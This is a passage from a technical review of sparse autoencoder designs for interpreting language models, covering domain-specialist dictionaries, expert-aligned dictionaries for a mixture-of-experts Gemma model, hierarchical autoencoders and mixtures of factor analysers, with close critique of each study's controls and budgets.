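Muhamed and colleagues used biographies of professors and nurses for the narrower specialist. They trained a classifier to predict profession from examples in which every professor was male and every nurse female, then removed the autoencoder features that encoded gender. The table shows the classifier's lowest accuracy across the combinations of gender and profession.

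| Features per dictionary | General | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| 4,096 | 48.6% | 78.8% |

A specialist with an eighth of the features did slightly better than the full general dictionary, which is encouraging for modular designs that give each subject a small expert. But the narrow general dictionary was a weak control because it was just the first 4,096 features of the full one, with no further training. The specialist started from the same features and then trained on text from the Pile, which a search system had selected using five of the biographies as examples. A fair control would have continued training on general text. The advantage at full width also nearly disappeared when the classifier was retrained after the features were removed (89.5% against 89.0%).

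In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on about 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of general autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. They matched the language model, layer, autoencoder type and width, and compared results across L0 values. The medical autoencoders explained 15 to 20% more variance, about twice the relative gain in the Qwen experiment, but this comparison had fewer controls.

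Gemma Scope differs from the medical autoencoders in its training data and parts of its training procedure, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the subject. To isolate it, O'Neill and colleagues would have needed to train a general autoencoder with their own procedure on 49 million tokens of ordinary text. They also put all the medical questions into a uniform format, so the medical autoencoders may have gained partly by learning that format. They did not test the medical autoencoders on general text, where the Qwen results suggest they would have done worse.

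A narrow subject does not necessarily require less data. In Koriagin and colleagues' 2026 study, a dictionary of about 32,000 features needed 80 million different activations for mathematical text, and 40 million for either Python code or general web text. The medical dictionaries had up to a million features. At 1,200 activations per feature, 49 million activations would be enough for only about 40,000 features.

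### Keeping a general dictionary open

Specialising an existing dictionary can also make it much worse at what it already does well. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) adapted a general autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B to United Nations debates in several ways, using one billion training tokens each time. Retraining all its features raised explained variance on the debates from about 0.69 to 0.850 but cut it on general text from 0.719 to 0.515.

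Their own method freezes the original dictionary and trains 1,024 extra features to reconstruct its error. This raised explained variance on the debates to 0.774 and left it unchanged at 0.719 on general text. The general features remain available for every input, much like the always-open expert that a reader suggested for Switch autoencoders. Adding 1,024 ordinary features and training only those also reached 0.774, though with an L0 of 64 instead of 61. For this subject, most of the benefit seems to come from adding features without changing the old ones, however the new ones are trained.

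The original dictionary had an L0 of 56 on the debates, so both methods also gained from having more active features. A control with 1,024 extra features trained on general text would show how much of the gain came from the added capacity. That capacity is unlikely to explain the results on Russian, where the same method raised explained variance from 0.455 to 0.725 with five more active features. With a public autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, which explained 0.657 of the variance on Russian text to begin with, the gain was only 0.056. The value of a subject expert therefore depends heavily on how well the general dictionary already covers the subject.

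## Experts inherited from the language model's own router

A learned router may divide the activations poorly, and subject labels may not suit them. A mixture-of-experts language model already has a division that works for the model itself, because its router has learned which experts should process each token. Bistras and Johnson reuse this division in NR-SAE, which gives each of the language model's experts a small dictionary and uses that dictionary only when the expert runs. In October 2026 they reported that NR-SAE explained more variance than three controls, each matched to it on different budgets. These results are good evidence that knowing the expert helps, but NR-SAE's largest margin was over a control that could not have done well.

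### One small dictionary per expert

Bistras and Johnson used layer 15 of the 30 layers in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, where eight of 128 experts process each token and each outputs a vector of 2,816 numbers. NR-SAE describes the eight outputs separately, before the layer multiplies them by their router weights and adds them together. For an output of expert *i*, it computes

ŷ = Dᵢ TopK₄(ReLU(Eᵢu + bᵢ))

where Eᵢ, bᵢ and Dᵢ are the encoder, bias and decoder of expert *i*'s dictionary, and *u* is the vector the dictionary reads. Each dictionary has 512 features and keeps the four with the highest scores. The whole autoencoder therefore stores 128 × 512 = 65,536 features, scores 8 × 512 = 4,096 of them for each token, and selects 8 × 4 = 32. Some selected features may have a coefficient of zero, so 32 is an upper limit on L0.

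In the Scale autoencoder, the open experts compete for the active features, so one expert can supply most of them. NR-SAE gives every selected expert four active features, even if one expert contributes far more to the layer's output than the others. Training does account for these contributions by multiplying each error by the router weight before squaring it, so an error in an output with a weight of 0.4 counts sixteen times as much as an equal error in an output with a weight of 0.1.

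NR-SAE leaves out Gemma's shared expert, which processes every token. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists 2,112 neurons for the shared expert and 704 for each of the others. The eight selected experts therefore contain 5,632 of the 7,744 neurons that run on a token, or about 73%.

### Reconstructing an output or predicting it

Bistras and Johnson trained two versions, an autoencoder and a transcoder. In the autoencoder, *u* is the expert's output, which the dictionary reconstructs. In the transcoder, *u* is the vector that enters the layer, and the dictionary predicts the expert's output from it.

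*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) develops transcoders to study what an MLP computes. Suppose an MLP turns the input (3, 0) into the output (0, 6). An autoencoder trained on the outputs can represent this output with an upward feature with a coefficient of 6, but the feature doesn't show what caused the output. A transcoder can learn a feature that detects the rightward direction in the input and adds the upward direction to the output, so it describes a step in the computation.

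This also makes it easier to connect features in different layers. The direct effect of an earlier transcoder feature on a later one is the earlier feature's coefficient times the dot product of its decoder column and the later feature's encoder row. Only the coefficient depends on the text, so researchers can study the connection without choosing example texts. Dunefsky and colleagues found one GPT-2 feature whose encoder row responded most to word fragments such as "kowski" and "chenko", which suggested that it detected Polish and other European surnames. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features interpretable.

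Prediction is harder than reconstruction because the transcoder must approximate the expert's computation from the input alone. In NR-SAE, all eight open dictionaries also receive the same input, and each must predict a different output from it.

### Four ways to assign the dictionaries

The three controls also process the eight outputs separately and select 32 features per token. Two of them assign dictionaries by router score rank, so one dictionary handles the output of the highest-scoring expert for each token, another handles the output of the second-highest, and so on. Each ranked dictionary must therefore handle outputs from any of the 128 experts.

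| | Aligned (NR-SAE) | Wide ranked | Narrow ranked | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary depends on | expert | rank | rank | expert, reassigned for each text sequence |
| Dictionaries × features | 128 × 512 | 8 × 8,192 | 8 × 512 | 128 × 512 |
| Stored features | 65,536 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Candidates per token | 4,096 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Encoder and decoder weights | 369 million | 369 million | 23 million | 369 million |
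| Times training selects an average feature | 4,900 | 4,900 | 78,000 | 4,900 |

If NR-SAE beats the wide ranked control, neither its size nor a larger choice of features can be the reason. The narrow ranked control matches the number of candidates instead. The shuffled control has the same architecture as NR-SAE, but for each sequence it randomly reassigns the 128 dictionaries to the 128 experts. Each token still has access to eight different dictionaries, but no dictionary can specialise in one expert.

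The table below shows explained variance after ten million training tokens, averaged over three random seeds. The brackets contain 95% intervals for NR-SAE's lead.

| Layout | Reconstruction | Prediction | NR-SAE's lead in reconstruction | NR-SAE's lead in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned (NR-SAE) | 0.518 | 0.432 | – | – |
| Wide ranked | 0.481 | 0.347 | 0.038 (0.035 to 0.040) | 0.085 (0.082 to 0.088) |
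| Narrow ranked | 0.458 | 0.371 | 0.061 (0.059 to 0.062) | 0.060 (0.058 to 0.062) |
| Shuffled | 0.387 | 0.118 | 0.131 (0.127 to 0.135) | 0.313 (0.308 to 0.320) |

The worst NR-SAE run beat the best run of every control on both tasks. Runs of the same layout differed by at most 0.005. With only three seeds, the intervals mostly reflect differences between text sequences, but NR-SAE's leads are much larger than the variation between seeds.

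### How much the expert's identity contributes

The narrow ranked control explained 88% as much variance as NR-SAE, although each of its dictionaries had only 512 features to cover the outputs of all 128 experts, while NR-SAE had 512 features for each expert. Most of what NR-SAE explains therefore doesn't depend on knowing which expert ran. However, the narrow control had an advantage in training because each of its features was used sixteen times as much.

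That advantage also helps explain why the shuffled control did worse than the narrow one despite storing sixteen times as many features. Its 128 dictionaries all had to learn the same general task, each from one-sixteenth as much data as a narrow ranked dictionary. Unless rank itself is informative, enough training should bring the shuffled dictionaries close to the narrow ranked ones, and NR-SAE's lead over the shuffled control would fall from 0.131 to about 0.061. The lead fell early in training, from 0.183 after two million tokens to 0.130 after five million, then levelled off as the learning rate declined.

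In prediction, the shuffled control had a more basic problem. The input determines which eight experts the router selects, but not which of the eight outputs a shuffled dictionary has to predict. The best it can do is predict an average of them. If the eight outputs were equally long, had equal router weights and were at right angles to one another, a perfect average would explain one-eighth of the variance, or 0.125. The control scored 0.118. The true limit is probably higher, because router weights vary and outputs may overlap, but the control would fall far short of NR-SAE even if its features were excellent. NR-SAE's lead of 0.313 therefore shows that a dictionary needs information about which output it is predicting, but it is little evidence of whether Gemma's division into experts is a good one. Bistras and Johnson acknowledge the problem and treat the lead as the value of all the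 information the router provides.

The ranked controls have a milder version of this problem. A token's input determines which expert holds each rank, so a ranked dictionary could in principle infer which expert to predict. But its encoder would have to reproduce the router's comparison of 128 scores, which is difficult with one matrix and a cut-off. Part of NR-SAE's lead in prediction therefore comes from its encoder not having to reproduce this comparison.

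Knowing the expert also narrows the possible outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the directions of the expert's 704 neurons, so it lies in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, out of the layer's 2,816. A random subspace of that size would contain a quarter of the output's squared length on average. Bistras and Johnson say that this restriction could account for part of NR-SAE's lead and that they have not measured how much.

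Counting dimensions alone probably overstates the benefit. If an expert's outputs were spread evenly over 704 dimensions, the best four of 512 perpendicular features would capture only about 4% of their variance. NR-SAE captures 52%, so the outputs must be concentrated in far fewer directions. The narrow ranked control's success suggests that different experts share many of these directions. *SD-MoE* (2026) also finds that the dominant directions in different experts' weights are highly aligned. In Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, it finds the same alignment in the strongest 1% of gradient directions, even though the experts process different tokens.

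Projecting each control's reconstruction onto the subspace of the expert that ran would measure the effect directly, without retraining. The true output lies entirely in that subspace, so the projection can only reduce the error. Any lead NR-SAE kept would have to come from something other than knowing the subspace.

### A short run and two missing baselines

Ten million tokens is very little training data. An average NR-SAE feature was selected about 4,900 times, while an average feature in Mudide and colleagues' dense autoencoder was active more than a million times. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes training transcoders on up to billions of tokens.

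The results also suggest that the wide ranked control needed more training. It did worse in prediction than the narrow one, 0.347 against 0.371, even though a dictionary with sixteen times as many features should do at least as well once fully trained. All the layouts used the same learning rate schedule, which may not have suited the widest dictionaries. However, the wide control fell further behind NR-SAE in reconstruction during the run, with the gap growing from 0.027 after two million tokens to 0.038 after ten million.

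The order of the experiments may also have favoured NR-SAE. Bistras and Johnson had trained the six NR-SAE runs for an earlier experiment and knew the results before they trained the 18 control runs. They had also consulted the evaluation text while developing the rule for selecting features. They fixed the comparisons before training the controls, but they recommend retraining NR-SAE alongside the controls and testing on new text.

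All the controls divide the outputs in ways that are unlikely to be very useful to a dictionary. Bistras and Johnson did not train a router over the same 128 dictionaries, as a Switch autoencoder does, so their experiment doesn't show whether Gemma's division is better than one an autoencoder could learn. They also did not compare NR-SAE with the experts' own neurons, which would require no dictionary training, or train a single dictionary on the layer's combined output. A comparison with that single dictionary could come out differently, because eight 704-dimensional subspaces together have enough dimensions to fill the whole space, so the combined output need not lie in a small subspace.

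Having fewer candidates did not make NR-SAE faster to train in either task, and the transcoder took 10 to 16% more processor time than the wide ranked control. Bistras and Johnson suspect the overhead of sending outputs to different dictionaries, the inefficiency of many small matrix multiplications, and an optimiser that updates every weight at each step, but they have not measured these separately.

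The evaluation of NR-SAE also did not include interpreting features or measuring loss recovered. Explained variance measures each of the eight outputs separately, but the layer adds these outputs, so their errors may cancel or reinforce one another. NR-SAE's effect on Gemma's predictions may therefore be better or worse than its score suggests.

### What language-model routers sort by

Most of the evidence from other models suggests that experts do not correspond to broad subjects. If each of Gemma's experts did handle one subject, the expert's number would roughly label every feature in its dictionary, and NR-SAE would resemble Luthra's experts, with the language model supplying the labels. NR-SAE's lead doesn't depend on experts specializing by subject, since a dictionary benefits from any grouping that makes an expert's outputs easier to predict.

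Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, used sparse autoencoders to test whether each expert has a single subject in two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE-1B-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they found the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would select it. They had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, while random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. The actual averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss, closer to random than to a single subject. One expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C code and to herbs and spices.

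The method may exaggerate how varied each expert's features are. Lasy and colleagues assigned each feature to at most one expert, so if several experts handled medicine, they would have to divide the medical features among themselves and fill the rest of their lists with others. But a simpler test also suggests that most experts are varied. Lasy and colleagues ran gpt-oss on text from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal documents and code. Most experts received tokens from each source no more often than those tokens occurred overall, though a few strongly favoured one source.

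They offer two reasons why a router might send unrelated subjects to the same expert. Herbs and C code rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference, as with features in superposition. Load balancing can also mix subjects, because when a training batch covers only a few, the balancing term pushes the router to spread each one over many experts.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic, arguing that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and that people can interpret them without training a dictionary. They had a language model describe each expert from the texts where it contributed most to the layer's output. Another model then used the description to pick out texts where the expert was active, with an F1 score above 0.8 for most experts. However, the expert was active in half of the test texts,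 so a model that always answered "active" would score 0.67.

Lasy and colleagues repeated the method on a harder test, in which only 15% of the examples were positive and always answering "active" would score 0.26. The method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss and 0.31 on OLMoE. Their own descriptions, based on 45 autoencoder features per expert, scored 0.49 and 0.60 respectively. Both accounts may be partly right, since an expert could contribute most to one clear task and still have many other uses. NR-SAE's dictionaries have to cover all of those uses.

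Specialization by subject is easier to find in the neurons inside experts than in whole experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons in six models by their contribution to the layer's output on texts from domains such as mathematics, medicine and code, and kept the top 6.25% for each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24%. The neurons that were important for only one domain were concentrated in certain experts, and the router sent those experts more tokens from that domain. But the same experts also contained neurons for other domains. This explains how a router can favour some experts for code even though no expert is dedicated to it.

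The router's scores are usually linear in the activation, so similar activations get similar scores, whatever makes them similar. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, confirmed this in five models and found that the resulting routing patterns are often hard to interpret. When they compared solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, different models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same share as one model's solutions to different problems. In the later layers of gpt-oss, an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon activated identical experts while the model was processing them, but the patterns diverged once it began generating its answers.

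*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) explains why a router's weights come to reflect those of its experts. When an expert processes an activation *x*, the training gradients for its row in the router and for each of its neurons' input weights are multiples of *x*, so both sets of weights build up from the same activations. In three language models, higher router scores went with stronger responses from the selected expert's neurons.

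To test how much of routing this explains, Ahrac and colleagues trained a small language model whose router had no learned weights. The router kept a running average of the activations sent to each expert and sent each new activation to the experts whose averages were closest to it in direction. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.40, only 2.6% higher than the 15.01 reached with a learned router. Much of what a router learns may therefore be how to cluster similar activations. An autoencoder's own router could plausibly learn such clusters too, so the missing comparison with a learned router is especially important for NR-SAE.

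The value of an inherited router may also depend on how the language model was trained. Ahrac and colleagues compared two models that differed only in how they balanced load across experts. The router's rows had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 to 0.63, depending on the layer, with the usual balancing term in the loss, and 0.13 to 0.32 with a method that adjusts a separate bias for each expert. More similar rows distinguish less clearly between experts, so the same autoencoder design might gain less from one model's router than from another's.

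In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) compared the directions that activations occupy when the router sends them to different experts. They studied six models, including the version of Gemma that Bistras and Johnson used. The differences between experts were about as large as the differences between neighbourhoods of activations sent to the same expert, so the experts do not divide the space into separate regions. The router's choices still mattered, because when they replaced a token's experts with others that are used equally often, the part of the activation that the experts' directions could not explain was typically 28% larger.

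These measurements cover the experts' inputs, and the outputs may overlap less. But if several of Gemma's experts process similar activations in similar ways, their dictionaries will probably learn some of the same features, as the experts in a Switch autoencoder did. Bistras and Johnson have not counted duplicates across the 128 dictionaries, so the number of distinct features among the 65,536 is unknown.

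## Dividing the space by parent feature or by region

Most of the modular designs so far rely on a router whose choices have no stated meaning. Two other designs divide the activations in a way meant to be interpretable. A hierarchical autoencoder, for example, uses a small dictionary of dog-related features only when its general "dog" feature is active. A mixture of factor analysers places each activation in one of thousands of regions, then describes where in that region it lies. Neither needs a load-balancing term. Both did well against ordinary autoencoders in some tests, but the comparisons left several budgets unequal, and it is unclear how to count active features in the second design.

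### A small dictionary under each broad feature

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) starts from a finding by Park and colleagues that language models represent a category with one direction that marks its presence and a low-dimensional subspace for the differences between its members. The vector for "corgi" is then the vector for "dog" plus a vector that distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

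The top level of the hierarchical autoencoder is an ordinary TopK autoencoder, whose features are the parents. Each parent also has a small autoencoder of its own, containing sub-features. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + UⱼSⱼ(Vⱼx)), summed over the *k* active parents

where zⱼ and dⱼ are parent *j*'s coefficient and direction. The matrix Vⱼ reduces the activation to four or eight numbers. Sⱼ is a TopK autoencoder that keeps only its highest-scoring sub-feature, and Uⱼ turns the result back into a full-length vector. The training loss also includes a tenth of the error that the parents would leave on their own, which discourages them from becoming mere switches for their sub-features.

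One parent feature responds to marriage, including the Hindi word "shaadi" and the Serbian "svadba", and has sub-features for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Another responds to airports and has sub-features for US airports, airport size and the word "airport". Keeping only one sub-feature per parent suits alternatives such as dog breeds, but it is a weakness for airports, because a large US airport fits two of the sub-features and the autoencoder can keep only one.

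Several parent features can be active at once, so a French contract can activate the small dictionaries for both French and legal language. A Switch autoencoder cannot use both dictionaries if they belong to different experts. Some sub-features will still likely be duplicated, because a parent for universities cannot use the "US" sub-feature under airports and would need its own.

### Little extra arithmetic, many extra weights

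Muchane and colleagues trained on one billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, recorded on Wikipedia articles in many languages. Their baseline was a TopK autoencoder. Each activation has 2,304 numbers, so the version with 16,384 parents and 16 sub-features per parent has the following budgets.

| Budget | Flat TopK | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Stored features | 16,384 | 278,528 |
| Active features | 32 | up to 64 |
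| Candidate features per input | 16,384 | 16,896 |
| Weights | 75.5 million | 380 million |
| Multiplications per activation | 37.8 million | 38.4 million |
| Training data | 1 billion activations, four passes | the same |

The two designs use nearly the same number of FLOPs. The sub-features add less than 2% to the arithmetic, because the autoencoder uses only 32 of the 16,384 small dictionaries at a time. The baseline also needs an auxiliary loss to revive dead features, and that loss uses as much compute in training as the hierarchy does.

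At every size tested, the hierarchical autoencoder explained more variance and damaged Gemma's predictions less than the flat one. Muchane and colleagues report that a version with 64 sub-features per parent matched a standard autoencoder while using a quarter of the compute. But it probably used more memory, because each parent's matrices U and V contain far more weights than its encoder row and decoder column. With 64 sub-features per parent, the hierarchical autoencoder has about nine times as many weights as a flat one with one feature per parent. If the baseline it matched was four times as wide as its top level, the hierarchical version stored more than twice as many weights as that baseline.

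The difference in the number of active features also matters. In the earlier JumpReLU measurements on Gemma 2 2B, doubling L0 cut the squared error by about a fifth, roughly as much as making the dictionary sixteen times wider. The hierarchical autoencoder has up to twice the L0 and seventeen times the width, so a large improvement is unsurprising. A flat autoencoder with 82,000 features and *k* = 64 would match it on weights and active features but need about five times as much arithmetic. If the hierarchical autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as this control, that would be strong evidence for the hierarchy.

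The hierarchical autoencoder also did better than the flat one on two other tests. The first measured absorption, in which a general feature stops activating on cases that a narrower feature covers. For example, a feature for female names might not activate on "Lily" because a narrower feature does. Absorption was lower in the hierarchical autoencoder and rose more slowly with width. The second test compared the eight strongest features at the end of a sentence with those at the end of its translation. English and French shared an average of 3.8 features in the hierarchical autoencoder and 3.1 in the flat one, and the other five language pairs also shared more in the hierarchical one. Some of this increase may occur because sub-features can represent language-specific detail, so the parent feature doesn't have to.

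### Parents and children that do not belong together

A sub-feature can activate only when its parent does, so their activating together is no evidence that the model has learned a real hierarchy. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found in *Tree SAE* that such pairs can be unrelated. In one example, a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" passed the usual test for being the child of a feature for time words such as "today" and "morning", because the time feature was weakly active on the party names. A feature that is active on a large share of tokens can pass this test as the parent of almost any other feature.

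They propose a second condition, that the parent's and child's directions should both align with the child's concept. To find the concept's direction, they train a linear classifier to recognise the inputs that activate the child. Applying this test to the hierarchical autoencoder's parents and sub-features would show how typical the marriage example is.

The Tree autoencoder is a better-matched test of whether a hierarchy helps. It assigns each feature below the top level to a parent and switches the child off whenever the parent is inactive. On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 features and the same L0 as a flat TopK autoencoder, it reconstructed activations better and contained more pairs that met both conditions. Extra features therefore cannot explain its advantage. The advantage may arise because a child's encoder row only has to distinguish between inputs that activate its parent, which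 is easier. However, the Tree autoencoder left more features dead than the others did. Its children also have full-length encoder rows, so it lacks the compact sub-dictionaries that save compute in the hierarchical autoencoder.

### Regions with a centre and local directions

Both hierarchical designs still build an activation by adding directions that mean the same thing everywhere. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model from the 1990s. It treats the activations as a collection of clouds, each stretched along a few directions of its own. An activation in region *i* is

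x = μᵢ + Wᵢz + ε

where μᵢ is the region's centre, the columns of Wᵢ are its local directions, z holds the coordinates along them, and ε is noise. The model assumes that z and ε follow normal distributions, so each region assigns a probability density N to every possible activation. If πᵢ is the overall share of activations in region *i*, the probability that *x* came from it is

rᵢ = πᵢNᵢ(x) / (π₁N₁(x) + π₂N₂(x) + …)

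A region's density falls off slowly along its local directions and quickly in others, so an activation that lies along one of those local directions can belong to the region even if another region's centre is nearer. The model estimates the local coordinates ẑᵢ by projecting *x* − μᵢ onto the local directions and shrinking the result slightly to allow for noise. The reconstruction is the average of μᵢ + Wᵢẑᵢ over all regions, weighted by rᵢ, and one region usually has most of the weight.

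Training adjusts the centres, directions and shares to make the observed activations as probable as possible. It has no sparsity penalty and doesn't force the regions to be equally common. Shafran and colleagues trained models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, on 100 million activations from two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

One region in Llama covers film and fiction genres. Moving an activation towards the region's centre makes words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance" more likely. The region's local directions separate fantasy, television series and spy stories. A narrower region covers the word "National", and its directions distinguish sports leagues from government bodies and historic registers. Broad concepts often span several regions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

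### When regions are cheaper, and when directions are

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers and lies on one of four line segments, each two units long. The segments are centred at (8, 6), (−6, 8), (−8, −6) and (6, −8), and each is perpendicular to the line from the origin to its centre. The point (7.4, 6.8) is one unit from the centre of the first segment, in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). A region model with one local direction per region can reconstruct this point exactly from just the segment's label and the coordinate 1.

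The toy dictionary with features for right, up, left and down needs two active features to represent the point (7.4, 6.8), with coefficients of 7.4 and 6.8. A single feature pointing at the centre of the segment would reconstruct the point as (8, 6), with a squared error of 1. If each coefficient or coordinate takes 7 bits, the region description takes 9 bits, with 2 to name one of the four segments and 7 for the coordinate. The global description takes 18 bits, with 4 to name the two features and 14 for their coefficients.

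Now suppose the activations fill a square, because two independent factors each vary from 0 to 10. Two global directions, right and up, describe any point with two 7-bit coefficients, or 14 bits in total. Both directions are always active, so no bits are needed to identify them. A region model with one local direction per region needs 128 parallel segments to cover the square with the same precision. Identifying the segment takes 7 bits and specifying the position along it takes another 7, so the description is no shorter. The model also has to store 256 vectors instead of two.

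A region with ten local directions can handle more factors, but the same problem occurs when there are more factors than directions. Suppose there are 20 independent factors, each either absent or present at a fixed strength. Ten local directions could represent ten of them, but the other ten have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs its own region, whereas a global dictionary needs 20 directions in total.

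The weights rᵢ cannot solve this because they add up to one, so they express uncertainty about which region an activation came from, not the presence of several things at once. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structuring Sparsity* on artificial data in which each point was the sum of a few points from separate low-dimensional shapes, such as circles and spheres. On average, the mixture recovered only 38% of the variance of each shape's contribution, while a TopK autoencoder recovered 53%. Adding the regions' contributions instead of averaging them raised the mixture's figure to 88%, so it had learned the local directions fairly well but combined them wrongly. Their own design, which adds several small subspaces together, recovered 93% to 97%, but they had generated the data to fit its assumptions.

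### How many features is a region?

Matching L0 means deciding what counts as one active feature. A region's description consists of a centre and ten coordinates, which suggests counting eleven features. But the individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating the local directions changes all ten without changing the model's probabilities. Shafran and colleagues therefore count the centre as one feature and the whole offset from it as another, which makes two per activation. In other work on multi-dimensional features, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) count only one feature for each active group of directions, however many coordinates it has. Counting every non-zero number would give 352,000 for the largest mixture,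 because every region has a non-zero probability.

Counting a region as one feature makes sparsity too easy to achieve. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an autoencoder with a separate direction for every activation, and a mixture with a separate region for every activation has the same problem. Counting it as eleven ignores that choosing a region determines all ten directions at once, whereas a dense autoencoder has to select each feature separately.

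*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) compares descriptions of activations by the number of bits needed to write them down. Each active feature requires bits to identify it and bits to record its coefficient. With 7 bits per coefficient, a typical autoencoder for GPT-2 needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for writing out all 768 numbers of the activation.

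By this measure, a description using one of 32,000 regions takes about 15 bits to name the region and 70 for its coordinates, or 80 if the coordinates include signs. A feature in a dictionary of 65,536 takes 23 bits, so the region description takes about as many bits as four features. In the hierarchical autoencoder, each active parent takes 21 bits and its sub-feature 11, so 32 pairs take as many bits as 49 features from a flat dictionary of 16,384, which is between the hierarchical autoencoder's two possible counts. A flat autoencoder with *k* = 49 would therefore be a reasonable control for description length.

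This simple count leaves out the reconstruction error and the size of the dictionary. Fel and colleagues account for both by adding the bits needed to correct the reconstruction to a set accuracy and a share of the bits needed to store the dictionary. On activations from the image model DINOv3, groups of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, shorter than those of an ordinary autoencoder. Even groups with 16 directions used only about three on average. If language models are similar, many of a region's ten coordinates may carry little information, but this needs to be measured.

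### Comparisons with public autoencoders

Shafran and colleagues compared their mixtures with existing autoencoders from Gemma Scope (65,536 features) and Llama Scope (131,072 features). They matched the language model and layer, but not the training data, width, L0, number of weights or amount of arithmetic. The table gives the budgets and squared errors for Gemma. The mixture has to compare an activation with every region's centre and local directions before assigning it to a region, so describing the activation with only one region saves no arithmetic.

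| | Gemma Scope | 1,000 regions | 8,000 regions | 32,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored directions and centres | 65,536 | 11,000 | 88,000 | 352,000 |
| Weights | 302 million | 25 million | 203 million | 811 million |
| Multiplications to encode | 151 million | 25 million | 203 million | 811 million |
| Error, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 |
| Error, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 |

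Shafran and colleagues write that the autoencoders had lower error than the mixtures in every setting, but their figures include exceptions. At layer 18 of Gemma, the largest mixture had slightly lower error than the Gemma Scope autoencoder, with 2.7 times as many weights. The mixture with 8,000 regions came within 2% of Gemma Scope's error at that layer, with a third fewer weights. At layer 6, even the largest mixture had 35% more error than Gemma Scope.

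At layer 8 of Llama, all three mixtures had less than a quarter of the autoencoder's error, probably because of a problem with the baseline autoencoder. Replacing each activation with the nearest of 1,000 centres, with no local directions, also gave less than a third of the autoencoder's error, which should not happen with a working dictionary of 131,072 features.

The centres-only method is a useful control elsewhere. At layer 6 of Gemma, 32,000 centres alone had an error of 1.104. Using 1,000 regions with ten local directions each gave about the same error with only 11,000 stored vectors.

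The mixtures' largest reported advantage is in interpretability. Shafran and colleagues measured how much of each description came from parts that a judge could relate to the context, weighting each part by its length. The mixtures scored 0.96 and the autoencoders 0.29. But the mixture's description has only two parts, and the tests differed. Human judges rated a local offset as interpretable if the activations closest to it within the region shared a concept that the farthest ones lacked. For the autoencoders, a language model judged each active feature separately, using an existing description of that feature. A centre also includes whatever all activations have in common. An autoencoder puts this in its decoder offset, which the measure does not count. A fairer test would apply the nearest-neighbour method to the autoencoder's active features taken together.

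The mixtures also did well at locating specific information. The RAVEL benchmark changes the part of an activation that a method associates with, for example, a city's continent, and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. For continents in Gemma, the mixture scored 85.7% and the autoencoder 71.7%. However, Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures, with 25 or 50 regions, on RAVEL's training examples and took the autoencoder's score from published results.

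A control with a single region, and as many local directions as each region of the mixture, matched the mixture on RAVEL, so dividing the space added nothing there. On a multiple-choice task in Gemma, the control scored 35.0%, compared with the mixture's 80.2%. But the mixture had at least 100 regions for this task, and therefore at least 100 times as many directions. Principal component analysis, which uses one global set of perpendicular directions, scored 77.9% on the same task, and on Llama it beat the mixture by 74.3% to 70.5%. The single region may therefore have failed because it had too few directions, not because the task requires separate regions.

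In a third test, Shafran and colleagues tried to steer the models' writing towards a concept. On Gemma, moving activations part of the way towards a region's centre had roughly twice the median score of adding an autoencoder feature, though using more regions brought no consistent gain. Much of the advantage depended on the type of intervention. In a separate trial at layer 18, moving activations towards a region's centre gave a mean score of 0.24, adding the centre to the activation gave 0.12, and adding an autoencoder feature gave 0.195.

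## Matching parameter counts: the Expander autoencoder

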